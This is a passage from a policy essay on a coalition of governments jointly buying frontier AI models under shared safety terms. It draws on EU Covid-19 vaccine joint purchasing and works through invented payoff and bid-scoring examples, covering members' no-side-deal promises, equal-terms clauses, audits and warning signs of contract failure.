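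Every member should receive the same summary of test and audit findings on the same day, so none can use private knowledge to get a better deal. Only named specialists should see the technical details. When EU governments bought Covid-19 vaccines together, all members of the steering board and negotiating team had to sign confidentiality and conflict-of-interest agreements, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020). A buyers' coalition needs the same agreements, particularly if a member funds its own AI company. The coalition should publish yearly totals of tests, breaches and exemptions so outsiders can judge whether the contract works.

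### The members' promise

A developer that dislikes the pooled contract will try to sell to the members one at a time, so the coalition needs its members to promise not to buy separately. Under the EU's vaccine agreement, participating governments agreed not to start their own advance purchases of a vaccine from the same manufacturer. A government had five working days to opt out of a proposed contract that obliged it to buy doses, and if it did, it could negotiate alone once the joint contract had been signed. A Commission spokesman said that buying together avoided "competition between Member States, both on doses and pricing", as quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *European Commission denies Germany breaking ranks on COVID-19 vaccines buying strategy*.

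Germany made a separate deal anyway for 30 million extra doses of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine in September 2020, while it held the EU's rotating presidency and was promoting the joint strategy, according to The Week's *Germany ‘violates’ EU joint vaccine scheme by buying 30 million extra doses*. In a letter to health ministers, the EU's health commissioner, Kyriakides (2021), warned that side deals could disrupt other countries' deliveries and make it unclear which contract's liability rules applied. She asked for copies of any such deals. The agreement set no penalty for side deals.

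Joint buying survived, and the EU later ordered up to 600 million doses of that vaccine. So a coalition can probably withstand one broken promise, at least when its members still need the joint supply. AI buyers may be easier to tempt away, because a developer can offer any of them a better price without running short of supply.

Suppose Canada and Japan each spend $100 million a year with one developer. Each values the safety terms at $30 million a year if both insist on them, but at only $10 million if the other leaves the coalition, because the developer then concedes less. If only one country leaves, the developer offers it 40% off, the discount Wilkinson reports for US agencies' usage charges. If both leave, the developer has less reason to discount and offers each 15% off. All the figures except the 40% discount are invented.

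| Yearly benefit | No equal-terms clause | With an equal-terms clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | $30 million each | $30 million each |
| Only Canada leaves | Canada $40 million, Japan $10 million | Canada $20 million, Japan $30 million |
| Both leave | $15 million each | $15 million each |

Without the clause, Canada does better by leaving, whether or not Japan stays. The same is true for Japan, so both leave and end up with half of what they would have had if both had stayed.

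An equal-terms clause requires the developer to give the remaining members any discount it gives a country that leaves. If the developer is willing to spend $40 million on breaking up the coalition, it now has to split the money between Canada and Japan. Canada would get $20 million for leaving, which is less than the $30 million it gets by staying. Japan would get the other $20 million as well as its weaker safety terms. Each country now does better by staying, whatever the other does.

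The clause works less well if members value safety differently. A government that thought the terms were worth only $10 million would still leave for $20 million. Such clauses can also discourage ordinary discounts, because a price cut for one customer must go to all of them. The coalition should therefore check them against competition law. A member that leaves still benefits from better weight security, which protects everyone, but it should at least lose access to incident notices and test findings.

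The clause can't bind a developer that never signs the contract. The members' promise therefore has to cover more than the vaccine agreement did:

"No member shall buy a frontier model from any developer on terms weaker than the pass/fail conditions in this contract. A member with an urgent security need may do so for up to six months if it tells the other members within five working days and shows them the terms."

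A shared contract also spreads its mistakes to every member. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that cooperative purchasing can lock many governments into the same terms. In the AI contracts it analyzed from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate and only 3% dealt with cybersecurity. Some of the contracts lasted a decade or more.

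A coalition can limit this danger by signing for three years, reviewing the terms annually and letting members add stricter terms. It also needs a voting rule, so that one cautious government can't block a correction to the contract. The vaccine agreement required at least four governments to support opening talks with a manufacturer, and four out of six would be a sensible threshold for reopening a clause.

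### A negotiation with six members and two bidders

In this invented example, the UK would spend $180 million a year, Japan $140 million, Canada $90 million, South Korea $80 million, the Netherlands $60 million and Australia $50 million, for a total of $600 million. The British figure is plausible, since the UK awarded £1.17 billion in AI contracts of all kinds in 2025, according to the Open Contracting Partnership.

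Developer A has the better model, and Developer B is smaller and more eager to win. The higher-scoring bidder will get 70% of the work and the other bidder will get 30%, so the members will have a second supplier from the start. Both companies accept the pass/fail conditions, but Developer A refuses the yearly audit because it doesn't want outsiders near its research systems.

| | Maximum | A's first bid | A's final bid | B's bid |
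|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the model | 45 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| Price | 25 | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| Access before public release (half a point per day) | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Yearly audit | 15 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **67** | **79** | **75** |

A's refusal puts it behind B. Moving from 30% to 70% of the work would bring A another $240 million a year in sales, or $36 million in profit at a 15% margin. If the audit and earlier test access would cost A $5 million, it has a good reason to look for a version of the terms it can accept.

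A offers to let auditors inspect its access lists, transfer logs and incident records, including those on research machines, but not its training files. It also extends early access from 10 to 20 days. In return, it withdraws an 8% discount and asks for six more months to obtain the SL3 certificate. The coalition agrees to the extra time because the certificate is a phased-in term, and scores the final bid at 79.

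The members pay about $34 million a year more than A's first price, which finance ministers might reasonably think is expensive. They also give up the chance to search A's training files for their documents, so they have to rely mainly on an officer's certificate that A has obeyed the ban on training. In return, they keep the checks on weight security and incident reporting, the auditor's right to publish every verdict to members, and the rule against using untested models.

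During the talks, A also offers Australia 40% off if it buys alone on standard terms, which would save Australia $20 million a year. Australia tells the other members and declines. Until the contract is signed, only the members' promise protects the coalition from such offers. Once it is signed, the equal-terms clause would oblige A to give the other five members the same discount on what they buy from it, which would cost A another $154 million a year.

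If A had kept refusing the audit, it would still have won 30% of the work. The members could have used its model for their hardest tasks, but they would have known little about its internal security. A pass/fail audit would have excluded A, and the members' cyber agencies might have pressed for an exception within weeks.

### Signs that the package is failing

Members should look for these signs at each annual review:

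- The developer describes almost every release as a minor update, so testers rarely get their full period.
- Regulators' published totals show serious incidents, but the duty desk has received no notices.
- The auditor marks more promises "could not check" than in the previous year.
- Members buy a growing share of their models outside the contract or keep using the exception for urgent needs.
- The second supplier's share shrinks until nobody could move work to it quickly.
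- The coalition postpones the same phased-in duty twice.

Any one of these may have an innocent cause, such as a year with few incidents or a developer releasing only minor updates. If several appear together, the members should reopen the contract before renewal, because every system they connect in the meantime makes it harder to leave.
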